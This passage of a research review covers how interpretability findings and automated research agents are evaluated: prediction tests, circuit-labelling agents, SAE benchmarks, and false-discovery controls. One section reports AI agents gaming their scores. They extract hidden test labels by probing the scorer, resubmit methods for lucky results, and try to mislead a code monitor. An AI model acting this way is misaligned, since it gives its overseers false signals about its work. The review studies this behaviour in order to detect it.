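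### Predicting a model without knowing how it works

Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that experiments on the prompt can test, and they exclude claims about internal computation. For example, "Gemma is misled by the parameter names" would be true whichever layers or features produced the error, so confirming it would not confirm a feature label that mentions parameter names. Zhong and colleagues likewise don't claim that their models store the hidden rule as a decision tree.

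In a separate experiment, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to answer CHIVE claims about its own behaviour, and it came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus reading the same transcripts. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on identical data about Qwen. Llama had no access to Qwen's internals but predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the same held with the roles reversed. Qwen's success is therefore not evidence that it was using its own internal state.

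They also trained models to explain their behaviour in free text. Those explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with specific predictions that were often wrong. The same explanation can therefore improve or worsen predictions, depending on how strong the predictor is.

A true finding about a model's internals can also fail this test because the predictor can't work out what follows from it. A model's weights, as Chen and colleagues point out, are a perfectly accurate account of how it computes its answers, but no person could use them to predict an answer.

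Supporting a claim about a model's internals usually takes an intervention. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) studied two models that judged moral dilemmas after the user had suggested that the dilemma's author was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered one model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5%, but the researchers found that this model openly acknowledged it in only 113 of 500 answers. To find where the suggestion acted, they kept an answer's text fixed and trained a small module to edit activations halfway through the network, so that the next-token predictions for the prompt with the suggestion would match those for the prompt without it, and vice versa.

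The edits that mattered most were in the wording of the question and in spaces, line breaks and punctuation, rather than in the words that made the argument. Im and colleagues then tested this on the unmodified model by copying activations at those positions from one run into the other. This transferred a substantial part of the suggestion's effect, changing how the model framed its reasoning and sometimes its verdict. The transcript alone would have given a predictor little reason to look at the line breaks.

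## Findings produced by autonomous research agents

Im and colleagues copied activations from one run of a model into another, and AI agents can now plan and run such experiments by themselves. AuditBench's investigator agents only had to name a planted behaviour. Other agents work out what a network's individual parts do or try ways of retraining it, deciding what to test next as they go. Researchers have judged this work by comparing it with human experts' published work or by measuring whether it achieves something.

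### Agreement with published circuits

A circuit is a small set of a network's components that together perform a task. Many of these components are attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. In a well-studied task called indirect object identification (IOI), GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". According to the published analysis, some heads detect which name occurs twice, others stop the model attending to that name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the end.

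Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that assigns roles to the components of six published circuits. The agent receives 20 example prompts and the list of components, so it doesn't have to find the circuit. In each round it reads the results of its last experiments, writes three to five hypotheses and requests new experiments. It can use the logit lens, check which tokens a head attends to, or replace a component's output with its output on a different prompt. It made about 14 tool calls per component over four or five rounds. Claude then grouped the components that seemed to do the same job.

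To score the agent, GPT-5 read each description and picked the published role that best matched it. The agent did fairly well, though it rarely matched the experts completely. In a one-shot baseline, Claude saw the tools' output on ten of the prompts and wrote its description in a single pass. This baseline did about as well, so letting the agent run its own experiments added almost nothing on this measure.

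An agent scored on agreement with expert labels loses marks for contradicting a label, even when its finding is more accurate. For example, one published analysis of IOI in Pythia-160M calls a certain head a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues ran the head on 150 examples of general text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

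The measure also ignores how the agent reached its answer. To test whether one IOI head needed human names, the agent replaced the people in the prompt with a company and its client. The one-shot baseline can't run such a test, but it gets the same score if it writes the same description. Experiments may help more where the score depends on the network itself. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) report in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* that an agent that tests competing explanations on purpose-written prompts improves on one-shot labels for features and neurons.

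### Answers the agent may already know

An agent can also match the experts because its language model was trained on their paper. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any tools, it listed individual heads by layer and number, with their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the circuit. Claude's recall was hard to spot from the agent's work because Claude never mentioned recognising the task, most of its descriptions used different terms from the paper, and its answers were imperfect even though it knew the published ones.

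Claude didn't appear to remember the paper on entity tracking, a task in which the model must identify which object is in which box. But it guessed an algorithm close to the published one. A simple task has only a few sensible solutions, so an agent can come close to the right algorithm without looking inside the network.

The same doubt applies outside circuit analysis. In Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent*, an agent had to find interesting features in an SAE trained on Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences. It found one that tracks ribosomal RNA, but researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already described that feature in the Evo 2 preprint. The agent tested the feature on a real bacterial genome, so the feature seems to behave as described. But rediscovering it is weak evidence that the agent could have found something nobody had published.

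To measure how much recall contributed, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results that the agent received from its tools:

corrupted result = (1 − α) · real result + α · shuffled result

The scores of the agent and the one-shot baseline both fell sharply once α passed 0.7, so both were using the evidence. If Claude were only reciting the IOI paper, its score should have stayed the same even at α = 1, where the results are pure noise. Below 0.7 the scores barely moved, which could mean that Claude was filling in the gaps from memory or that the real pattern was still visible through the noise.

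### Checking roles by swapping components

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't need a published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's output almost unchanged. One set of a head's weights determines which tokens it attends to, and another determines what it passes on. The researchers swapped each set separately for every pair of heads and computed

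distance(h₁, h₂) = ½ · (d_attend + d_pass)

where each d measures how far the swap moved the model's next-token predictions, averaged over 40 prompts. It is 0 if the predictions didn't change. They then checked whether heads lie closer to their own group than to other groups. For each head, the silhouette score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the average distance to the rest of the head's own group and b is the average distance to the nearest other group. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the score is 0.6. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives the average score over all heads for five of the circuits.

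| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent, average run | One-shot, average run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent and the one-shot baseline both beat random grouping, but the agent again had no consistent lead over the baseline. The experts usually beat both. Groupings that scored well tended to agree with the experts' groups, except on Pythia-160M, where score and agreement were almost unrelated (rank correlation 0.03). The "previous-token" label in that circuit is doubtful, so errors in the experts' groups may partly explain the weak correlation.

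The swap test checks how an agent groups heads but not how it describes them. An agent that correctly groups all the name movers but describes them as punctuation heads gets the same score as one that describes them correctly. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept and don't claim that it solves the other problems.

Another way to keep agents from relying on recall is to test them on circuits that nobody has written about. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) deliberately left out IOI and used 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, so the role of each of their 163 components is known. Their best agent chose the right role from a list of five for 79% of the components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role. Its free-text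 descriptions were weaker, and no model scored above 0.59 out of 1 on this task.

The stronger models usually started with sensible hypotheses but then planned incomplete tests, wrote code that crashed, or left questions unresolved. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its code runs finished without an error. The circuits they studied have two components on average, so the results are weak evidence of how well an agent would do on a large model.

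### SAEScientist-Bench

*SAESCIENTIST-BENCH* (Tan, He and colleagues, September 2026) scores agents on measurements but still uses human choices as a reference. The benchmark gave ten agent configurations 20 concepts each, such as Portuguese text, tax filings and reports of clinical symptoms. For each concept, the agent had to pick the feature that best represents it from the 131,072 features of an SAE for Gemma-2-9B. The agent wrote test texts, and an interface showed which features fired on them and how strongly. The agent never saw the texts used for scoring or the expert's feature, which came from Neuronpedia.

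The final feature gets three scores:

rank = 100 · 2·r_expert / (r_agent + r_expert)

activation = 100 · (2·AUROC − 1)

steering = 100 · (T_feature − T_control) / 4

Here r is a feature's average rank when all features are ordered by how strongly they fire on texts about the concept. The AUROC measures how well the feature separates those texts from others, including confusing ones such as an English text about Portuguese. T is a judge's rating, from 0 to 4, of how strongly the model's replies express the concept. T_control is the higher of the ratings without steering and with steering in a random direction of the same length. Negative activation and steering scores count as 0.

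| Score | Best agent | Weakest agent | Expert's feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 75.35 (Claude Opus 5) | 46.92 | 100 |
| Activation | 92.91 (Kimi K3) | 83.36 | 98.92 |
| Steering | 31.47 (Grok 4.6) | 20.54 | 57.75 |
| Average of the three | 65.82 (Kimi K3) | 50.27 | 85.56 |

The agents nearly matched the experts at finding features that respond to a concept, but the best of them reached only 54% of the expert score for steering. On the Portuguese task, the features chosen by four agents produced no Portuguese on six test prompts. This fits Arad and colleagues' distinction between features that detect a concept and features that produce it. The interface showed only activations, so the agents had to choose steering features from evidence about what those features detect. Some of the expert features came from Neuronpedia's steering presets, which gave the experts an advantage in steering.

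The rank score is harder to justify. On the Portuguese task, GPT-5.6 Sol chose a feature that separated the texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the expert's feature (88.8 against 85.0). But GPT-5.6 Sol's feature fired weakly, so its average position was about 49 times further down the list and its rank score was 3.97. This reduced its overall score to 64.2, against 95.0 for the expert's feature, although either one would have worked well for detecting or producing Portuguese.

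The steering score also does not account for damage to the rest of the reply. The only safeguard is that the researchers limit the steering strength beforehand. On a task about property listings, Kimi K3 accepted a broader feature that Sol and Grok had rejected. The feature steered better, but the share of broken replies rose from 32.5% to 52.5%. AxBench would have scored many of those replies zero.

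Agents often designed a good test and then misread the result. When looking for a Portuguese feature, Claude Opus 5 wrote the same sentence in Portuguese, Spanish and English. The feature it chose fired more strongly on the English (4.50) than on the Portuguese (3.81), but Opus submitted it anyway. GLM-5.2 tested its feature for clinical symptoms on a medical history that mentioned none. The feature fired at 70.25, which GLM-5.2 dismissed as negligible in its report. The feature was probably responding to the format of clinical documents.

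The same skill worked well when Opus 5 was looking for a feature for cats. One candidate fired on sentences about cats but also on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", so Opus concluded that it detected the letters "cat" and chose the expert's feature instead.

The main results compare the agents with one another and with experts, but not with a simple rule, such as submitting the feature with the largest gap between texts about the concept and other texts. Without that comparison, it isn't clear how much the agents' reasoning adds to what anyone could get from the interface by supplying good examples.

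### Agents that only have to fix the problem

Anthropic's work on automated alignment researchers does not use an expert's answer at all. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 train a known fault, such as sycophancy, deception or giving in to jailbreaks, out of small open models. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading each other's results. Each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

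Three to five public benchmarks measured each fault. For each benchmark, the researchers computed

share closed = (new score − untrained score) / (perfect score − untrained score)

and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. With shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.43, while the ordinary mean is 0.63. A method therefore has to improve every benchmark to do well. The evaluation also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

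The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing reduced nearly all the faults in automated conversations designed to provoke them, and kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 researchers with AI safety experience on all seven faults for which the researchers had proposed one. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers had up to eight hours to submit an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores.

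These results are good evidence that the methods work, but much weaker evidence for the agents' explanations of why they work. Before each training run, the agent writes a "mini-paper" with its motivation, training objective and data. The system stores this text before any result arrives, so the agent can't invent a reason afterwards, and a monitor rejects the method if the code does something materially different. But nobody tests whether the stated motivation is correct. An agent might claim that its training makes a model less deceptive by strengthening its grasp of the truth, but the gain would be the same if the training just taught the model to give cautious answers.

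Additional comparisons can help decide between explanations. The agents' methods became more complex and scored higher over a run, but when Chen and colleagues compared methods from the same stage, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed. Complexity may therefore not explain the higher scores. Testing predictions on new cases, as in CHIVE, could also help. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) values explanations that pass such tests, even if they ignore the model's internals. Anthropic's evaluation, however, did not require the mini-papers to include predictions.

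Most of the methods needed no finding about the model's internals. For sycophancy, 98% followed a published recipe of training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Jailbreaks were an exception, since agents combined further training with editing the model's "refusal direction", which human interpretability researchers had identified earlier. The evaluation scored the combined method, so it doesn't show how much the edit contributed. The agents' methods are now a strong baseline for any interpretability method that targets the same faults.

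### How Mechanist checks its own claims

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of four agents meant to produce both an explanation and a useful result. The agents propose a hypothesis, run experiments, verify the conclusions and decide what to revise. The verification agent checks that every reported number comes from an experiment that finished, then tests whether the conclusion holds with a different method, dataset or model. If it doesn't, another agent reads the verification results and a review by GPT-5.4, a model from a different company, and sends the work back to the hypothesis or experiment stage. The loop ends when the conclusion holds up or the revision budget runs out.

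In one case study, Mechanist looked at how models handle other people's mistaken beliefs. If told that James thinks the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, a model may wrongly say the final is there, or say James thinks it is in New Jersey, where it really is. In Pythia-1B, Mechanist identified one attention head for reporting James's belief and three for stating the facts. Setting the first head's output to zero cut accuracy on James's belief from 0.86 to 0.34 but left accuracy on the facts at 0.71. Removing the other three cut accuracy on the facts from 0.78 to 0.21. Removing random heads had little effect.

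Mechanist then applied this finding to a task. It trained a small probe to recognise which kind of question the model was answering and amplified the matching heads. The net gains were 15.3%, 8.8% and 3.5% on three Pythia models of increasing size, compared with 1.6%, 3.1% and 0.1% for a hint in the prompt. This is the comparison that Marks asks for, but a prompt is a weak baseline here because Pythia models are not trained to follow instructions. The advantage over the prompt also shrank as the models grew.

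In another case, Mechanist searched the descriptions of SAE features for Evo 2 and picked one associated with α-helices, a common coiled shape in proteins. Turning it up raised the predicted share of α-helix in the generated proteins from 43.8% to 56.6%. Turning up a random feature gave 43.2%, so the description was useful. The baselines leave out the usual approach of generating many sequences and keeping the best ones. Another model predicted the protein structures, and nobody has confirmed them in a laboratory.

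The checks may miss some mistakes because Claude Opus 4.7 powers both the agent that runs the experiments and the agent that verifies them. They can also miss errors in the written report. For a case study on unsafe laboratory advice, the main text lists Qwen3.5-9B as the model that generated the training data, but the appendix lists Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This discrepancy matters because, in the standard version of the experiment, the model that generates the data and the model that learns from it start from the same base model.

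Wang and colleagues also had Mechanist test the claims of 16 published papers without access to the papers or their code. Three human experts rated its work between 83% and 92% on data use, experimental design, execution and analysis, about 9 to 13 points above that of Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent. The ratings give credit for proper controls and real interventions, so they measure the research process, which Haklay and colleagues' scores did not measure. But each system was given the claim in advance, and its language model may have been trained on the paper.

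An outside check can find many errors. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an agent that reruns the code behind interpretability research. They tried it on 30 projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility problem, under a strict rule that counted a single failure in three runs. The agent found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers identified, and 51 that they missed. In one case, a research agent reported a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit, but the rerun gave 0.72. When the checking agent could not run code, its agreement with the human reviewers fell from above 80% to about 45%.

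### Agents that raise the score without doing the task

Judging agents by results creates a different problem, because an agent can improve the score without improving what the score measures. The clearest examples come from an earlier Anthropic project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), which asked agents to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weak one, and 1 means it does as well as if trained on correct labels. Human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning existing methods, while nine agents reached 0.97 in five days.

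The agents also found shortcuts that none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was usually right. On programming problems, they ran the code to see whether it worked. They retrained models with many random seeds and kept the one that scored best. They extracted the hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, at about ten over hundreds of hours.

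On new data, the best method also worked for mathematics and programming, while another worked for mathematics but not programming. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on a production model, it gained 0.5 points, which could have been noise. The researchers warn that if agents optimise only for results, science could become an effort to raise scores without understanding anything.

In the later project, Chen and colleagues tried to block these routes by keeping the test examples from the agents and having a monitor read their code. They still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score better by chance. In others, it tried to mislead the monitor or built training data that copied a benchmark's format. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three. The count includes only detected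 cheating, and the researchers note that their agents weren't trying hard to hide it.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and counts how often agents take them. It attributes the shortcut-taking partly to vague goals and broad permissions. But choosing agents by score doesn't always make them cheat more. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), an agent rewrote its own software many times, and the process kept versions that scored well. On a separate set of programming tasks, the cheating rate was 55% for the original agent, 32% for a late version, and 39% for a version designed by people.

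In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a researcher left Claude to improve an SAE's score on SynthSAEBench, and the F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight. After another day and a few suggestions, the SAE matched logistic regression. Claude had found and adapted a dictionary-learning algorithm from 2010, so some of the gain came from a real idea. But the researcher suspected that much of it came from over-optimising for one artificial dataset, and planned to test the new SAE on versions of the dataset with different properties.

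## How the test can accept a false finding or reject a true one

The researcher who left Claude to improve an SAE overnight got a higher score but doubted what it meant. The same doubt applies to any downstream test. A wrong finding can pass (a false acceptance) because the score rose for unrelated reasons, and a correct finding can fail (a false rejection) because it left the score unchanged.

### Gains that come from somewhere else

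A test with a weak baseline can easily accept a false finding. In AxBench, the SAE features that Wu and colleagues tested steered worse than prompting, but on average they steered better than the direction along which a concept's activations vary most, and better than the weights of a linear probe trained to detect the concept. If the researchers had used only those two baselines, SAE features would have ranked first. SHIFT looked strong for a similar reason until word deletion matched its performance.

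A false finding can also pass the test when it comes with other useful information. Suppose an AI agent has to work out why a chatbot gives bad advice about refunds. It receives a feature labelled "refund policy" and the 20 replies on which the feature fires most strongly. The agent may solve the problem by reading the replies, in which case it would have done just as well with a wrong label.

If enough candidate findings are tested, some will pass by luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Some places in its brain seemed to respond because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of places tested. The paper supports judging explanations by their usefulness, but argues that a usefulness benchmark can also produce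 such false findings. It calls for uncertainty estimates and comparison with a version of the system or data in which there is nothing to find.

### Swapping in a random feature or a wrong label

Researchers can test whether a finding's content produced a gain by replacing one part of the finding and running the task again. If the score holds when they give the feature another feature's label, the label's meaning contributed nothing. If it holds when they keep the label but substitute a random feature, the choice of feature didn't matter.

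The real and random features have to be tested under the same conditions, including the same amount of tuning. If a researcher tries 14 steering strengths for the real feature and one for the random feature, the real feature has 14 chances to score well by luck.

A single swap can also mislead, because the random replacement may happen to be unusually good or bad. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the arithmetic for repeated swaps. With B random versions, the smallest p-value that the test can produce is

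p = 1 / (B + 1)

If the real label beats all 20 random ones, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. That is workable for one finding. With 16,000 labels, a test at the 5% threshold would accept about 800 even if every label were wrong. The strictest standard correction divides the threshold by the number of labels, which would require comparing each label with about 320,000 random ones.

The random replacement also has to be a fair control. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares feature directions with random directions that distort the activations by the same amount. On all three models, only the feature directions damaged unrelated tasks. In unlearning, where a lower score on the target counts as success, a feature with a wrong label could therefore beat a random direction simply because it does more damage. Another real feature with an unrelated label is a better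 control, which Farrell and colleagues used for their question about bats.

### Trained dictionaries against random ones

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to whole dictionaries in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with some parts fixed at random values. In the frozen-decoder version, every feature's direction stays random while the encoder and other parts learn. In the frozen-encoder version, the weights that determine what each feature responds to stay random, while the thresholds and directions learn. The soft-frozen version lets each direction change as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stays at 0.8 or above.

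They ran standard tests on all of them. The probing test uses a single feature as a classifier. The editing test overwrites some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The table gives the results for one SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs.

| Dictionary | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
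|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarise their results as baseline scores of 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, against 0.72 on both for trained SAEs, and conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs. But the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on both tests. Across all their layers, models and baselines, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

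The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction learned in training, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A random direction in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional space would typically have a similarity of about 0.02 to any given direction.

The result is still a reason to trust these scores less. A frozen decoder with 73,728 random directions scored within 0.03 of the trained SAE at probing, and Korznikov and colleagues note that with so many features, some will match a concept by chance. Label scores had the same problem here as in Heap and colleagues' random networks, with labels for the soft-frozen dictionary predicting activations with a score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the trained one.

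Trained SAEs can pass a control of this kind. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAE features to match items in areas such as formal mathematics and biomedical vocabulary. It compares the trained SAE with an entirely random encoder that has the same number of features (131,072) and is calibrated to have about as many active at once. The researchers decided before the comparison that they would keep their claim if the trained SAE was significantly ahead on at least 12 of 16 tasks, and describe the work differently if the random encoder was within noise of it on at least 8.

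The trained SAE did significantly better than the baseline in 16 of the 17 comparisons and tied in the other. On formal mathematics it led by 0.10 to 0.55 in mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the correct answer. This supports the dictionary but not any automatic labels, because the matching doesn't use them. The baseline was also weaker than Korznikov's, since no part of its encoder was trained, and it did worse than the model's raw activations on every task.

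### True findings that fail

A correct finding about a feature can fail a test because the feature has a bad label, as the gains from relabelling in the steering experiments suggest. The reference data can also be wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen note that a Stack Exchange post about applying for a PhD may mention Europe without having a "Europe" tag. If a feature for Europe fires on that post, the correct detection is scored as an error. Because passing mentions rarely make a feature fire on a large share of a post, Jørgensen and Hansen reduce such errors by setting up their scoring to favour high cut-offs. A feature then counts as detecting a topic only when it fires on a large share of the post.

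A test can also reject a true label because the task tests a different claim from the one the label makes. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, some features were labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because they fired most strongly on text where a model points out that it is an AI. Turning them up gave Qwen a contemplative voice and made Gemma write as a collective "we". A steering test would reject the label, even though it may correctly describe when the features fire. A detection test would be a better way to check that description.

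A third possibility is that the agent can't exploit the finding, which is part of the tool-to-agent gap in AuditBench. Researchers can check for this by giving the same finding to a more capable agent or by spelling out its implications. If the score then rises, the finding contained useful information that the first agent missed.

The baseline may also leave no room for improvement, as with the dense probe for harmful requests, which was already almost perfect. A baseline with a little room left can still hide a real gain. Suppose an agent gets 194 of 200 questions right without the finding. A perfect tool could add only six correct answers, or three percentage points, and the standard error of the baseline score is 1.2 points. A useful but imperfect tool would probably produce a gain too small to distinguish from noise. Harder questions would leave more room for a measurable gain.

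### What an average says about one feature

Most of the published comparisons score a method over many findings. AxBench also reports how often each steering method beat the SAE feature on individual concepts, counting a tie as half a win.

| Method compared with the SAE feature | Win rate, average of four layers | Lowest and highest layer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.5% | 90.0% and 99.1% |
| Difference-in-means | 58.7% | 52.2% and 64.3% |
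| Direction of greatest variation | 43.1% | 42.1% and 45.4% |
| Linear probe's weights | 43.0% | 40.4% and 45.6% |

(The paper's text gives 61.6% for difference-in-means, but the four layers in its table average 58.7%.)

Difference-in-means had an average steering score 45% higher than the SAE features', but it won only a modest majority of the concepts, so the SAE feature was probably as good or better for many concepts. Against prompting, SAE features won outright on at most 5.5% of concepts, about 27 of the 500 at each layer. The true number is lower if there were ties, which seem likely because so many answers scored zero.

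Those 27 or so features may have beaten prompting by chance, because each feature's score rests on only five instructions. Suppose prompting is better for every concept, and a comparison over five instructions picks the wrong winner 5% of the time. Prompting would then lose about 25 of 500 comparisons, close to the observed number.

Rerunning the 25 winning features on new instructions would help show whether they won by luck. One or two would win again if it was luck, and most would if they really steer better than a prompt. Without the rerun, the average is good evidence that an engineer should try a prompt first, but it doesn't show whether a particular feature works or whether its label is right.

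### How much a pass is worth

How far to trust a finding that passes depends on how many of the candidates were right to begin with. Let π be the share of candidate findings that are right, s the share of right ones that pass, and f the share of wrong ones that pass. Then

share of accepted findings that are right = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

In an invented example, an AI system writes 16,000 feature labels, of which 20% are right. The test accepts 60% of the right labels and 5% of the wrong ones. It therefore accepts 1,920 of the 3,200 right labels and rejects the other 1,280. It also accepts 640 of the 12,800 wrong labels, so a quarter of the accepted labels are wrong, even though the test rejects 95% of wrong labels. If only 2% of the labels were right, the same test would accept 192 right labels and 784 wrong ones, and about 80% of the accepted labels would be wrong.

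We can add a second task with the same pass rates and assume that passing one task doesn't make a wrong label more likely to pass the other.

| Rule for accepting a label | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Wrong share of accepted | Right labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the first task | 1,920 | 640 | 25% | 1,280 |
| Passes both tasks | 1,152 | 32 | 2.7% | 2,048 |
| Passes at least one of the two | 2,688 | 1,248 | 32% | 512 |

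Requiring both passes removes nearly all the wrong labels but also rejects almost two thirds of the right ones. Accepting either pass keeps most of the right labels but lets in almost twice as many wrong ones. A developer who acts on labels without further checks would want the strict rule, while someone looking for leads to investigate might prefer the lenient one.

The benefit of the strict rule depends heavily on the tasks being independent. If half of the 640 wrong labels passed the first task for a reason that carries over to the second, such as a judge that gives vague labels high scores, those 320 would pass again, and about 22% of the accepted labels would still be wrong. Two steering tasks with the same judge therefore provide much weaker evidence than a steering task and a detection task scored against human labels.

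Real error rates can be worse than in the invented example. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that look for patterns in another model's outputs, such as whether a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, or whether an image generator favours cats of one colour. Some of the agents were modelled on AuditBench's investigator. The researchers retested each claimed pattern with 100 new queries and estimated the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of accepted claims that are false. It ranged from about 0.4 to 0.95, depending on the method.

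They then added a statistical filter. An agent spends half of its queries proposing claims, and the other half go to testing those claims on fresh outputs. Each test gives a p-value, which the filter converts into a measure of evidence called an e-value:

E = κ·p^(κ − 1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 fixed beforehand. With K candidate claims and a target false discovery rate of α, the basic filter accepts the k claims with the most evidence, for the largest k at which each of them has

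E ≥ K / (αk)

For example, accepting 20 of 100 claims at a target of 10% requires each accepted claim to have an E of at least 50. If κ is 0.5, that means a p-value of 0.0001 or less, far stricter than the usual threshold of 0.05.

The filter brought the false discovery rate down to around the 10% target, though it exceeded the target on some tasks. It also reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average for the same number of queries. Part of this loss comes from having to fix K, the number of claims allowed for, in advance. An agent that allows for 200 claims but tests only 100 faces a threshold twice as high as it needed. Madras and colleagues' own method, DISCO, sets the threshold by the number of claims actually tested, and it found more true patterns than comparable methods with the same target.

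Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a related correction to a model's internals. The study took the 512 most active features of an SAE for Pythia-70M and asked which of them carry information about whether a film review is positive. Each feature got a "knockoff", an artificial copy that preserves its correlations with the other features but has no link of its own to the review's sentiment. A classifier then received the features and the knockoffs together, and each feature's score was

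W = |weight on the feature| − |weight on its knockoff|

A feature with no real signal is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so the number of large negative scores estimates how many large positive scores are due to chance. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, the method selected 129 features with scores of at least 0.158, so at most 11 features had scores of −0.158 or below. The guarantee assumes that the knockoffs imitate the features' distribution well. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, although SAE features are often exactly zero.

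Enkhbayar describes the other 383 features as noise or spurious correlations, but the method doesn't support that because it limits false acceptances, not false rejections. It could easily reject a feature with a weak but real signal, or one that shares its signal with a similar feature. In the invented example, the 13,440 labels that failed the first task include 1,280 correct ones, nearly one in ten.

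## Should usefulness be required?

A test that requires a measurable gain rejects some true findings, as the rejected labels in the invented example show. None of the researchers below wants to discard everything that fails such a test. They disagree about how long a finding may go without helping anyone, what makes it believable in the meantime, and whether people working on AI safety have time to wait. Most of them were thinking of findings made by human researchers, and all of their positions are somewhat harder to defend when AI writes the findings.

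### Shannon explains himself to AT&T

At the end of the talk in which he proposed his downstream test, Marks imagined three conversations set in 1955, in which Claude Shannon, who founded information theory at Bell Labs, has to justify his work to Cleo Craig, the head of AT&T. In the first, Shannon says that the theory is interesting in itself. In the second, he points to its applications within information theory, which Marks compares to defending interpretability by what it reveals about neural mechanisms. In the third, he points to a problem that nobody else can solve. Marks prefers this answer even if the problem is a toy one. Craig might still ask why anyone should care about the toy problem, but the conversation can progress from there.

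A commenter argued that the elegance of information theory was the best way to predict that it would prove useful far outside its original field. Marks disagreed, because many elegant mathematical structures have no use. If an elegant framework has gone a reasonable time without an application, he sees little reason to expect one later. He conceded that once a framework has enough applications, its elegance may be stronger evidence of wide usefulness than one more application.

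The commenter's example is a theory we already know succeeded, so it is weak evidence of how often elegance predicts success. Elegance also can't help much in judging most findings that AI systems produce, because a label such as "responds to legal language" can be right or wrong but not elegant.

Marks also uses downstream tasks to judge how far a field is from its goals. Some neuroscientists have long hoped that their insights would lead to a strong truth serum, but as far as he knows, no serum based on neuroscience works better than alcohol. He warns that he may have the neuroscience wrong. The field could be a few insights away from beating alcohol or hopelessly far from it, and we can't tell which from the insights alone. Beating simple methods, even on a toy task, is some evidence that a field is close to its goals.

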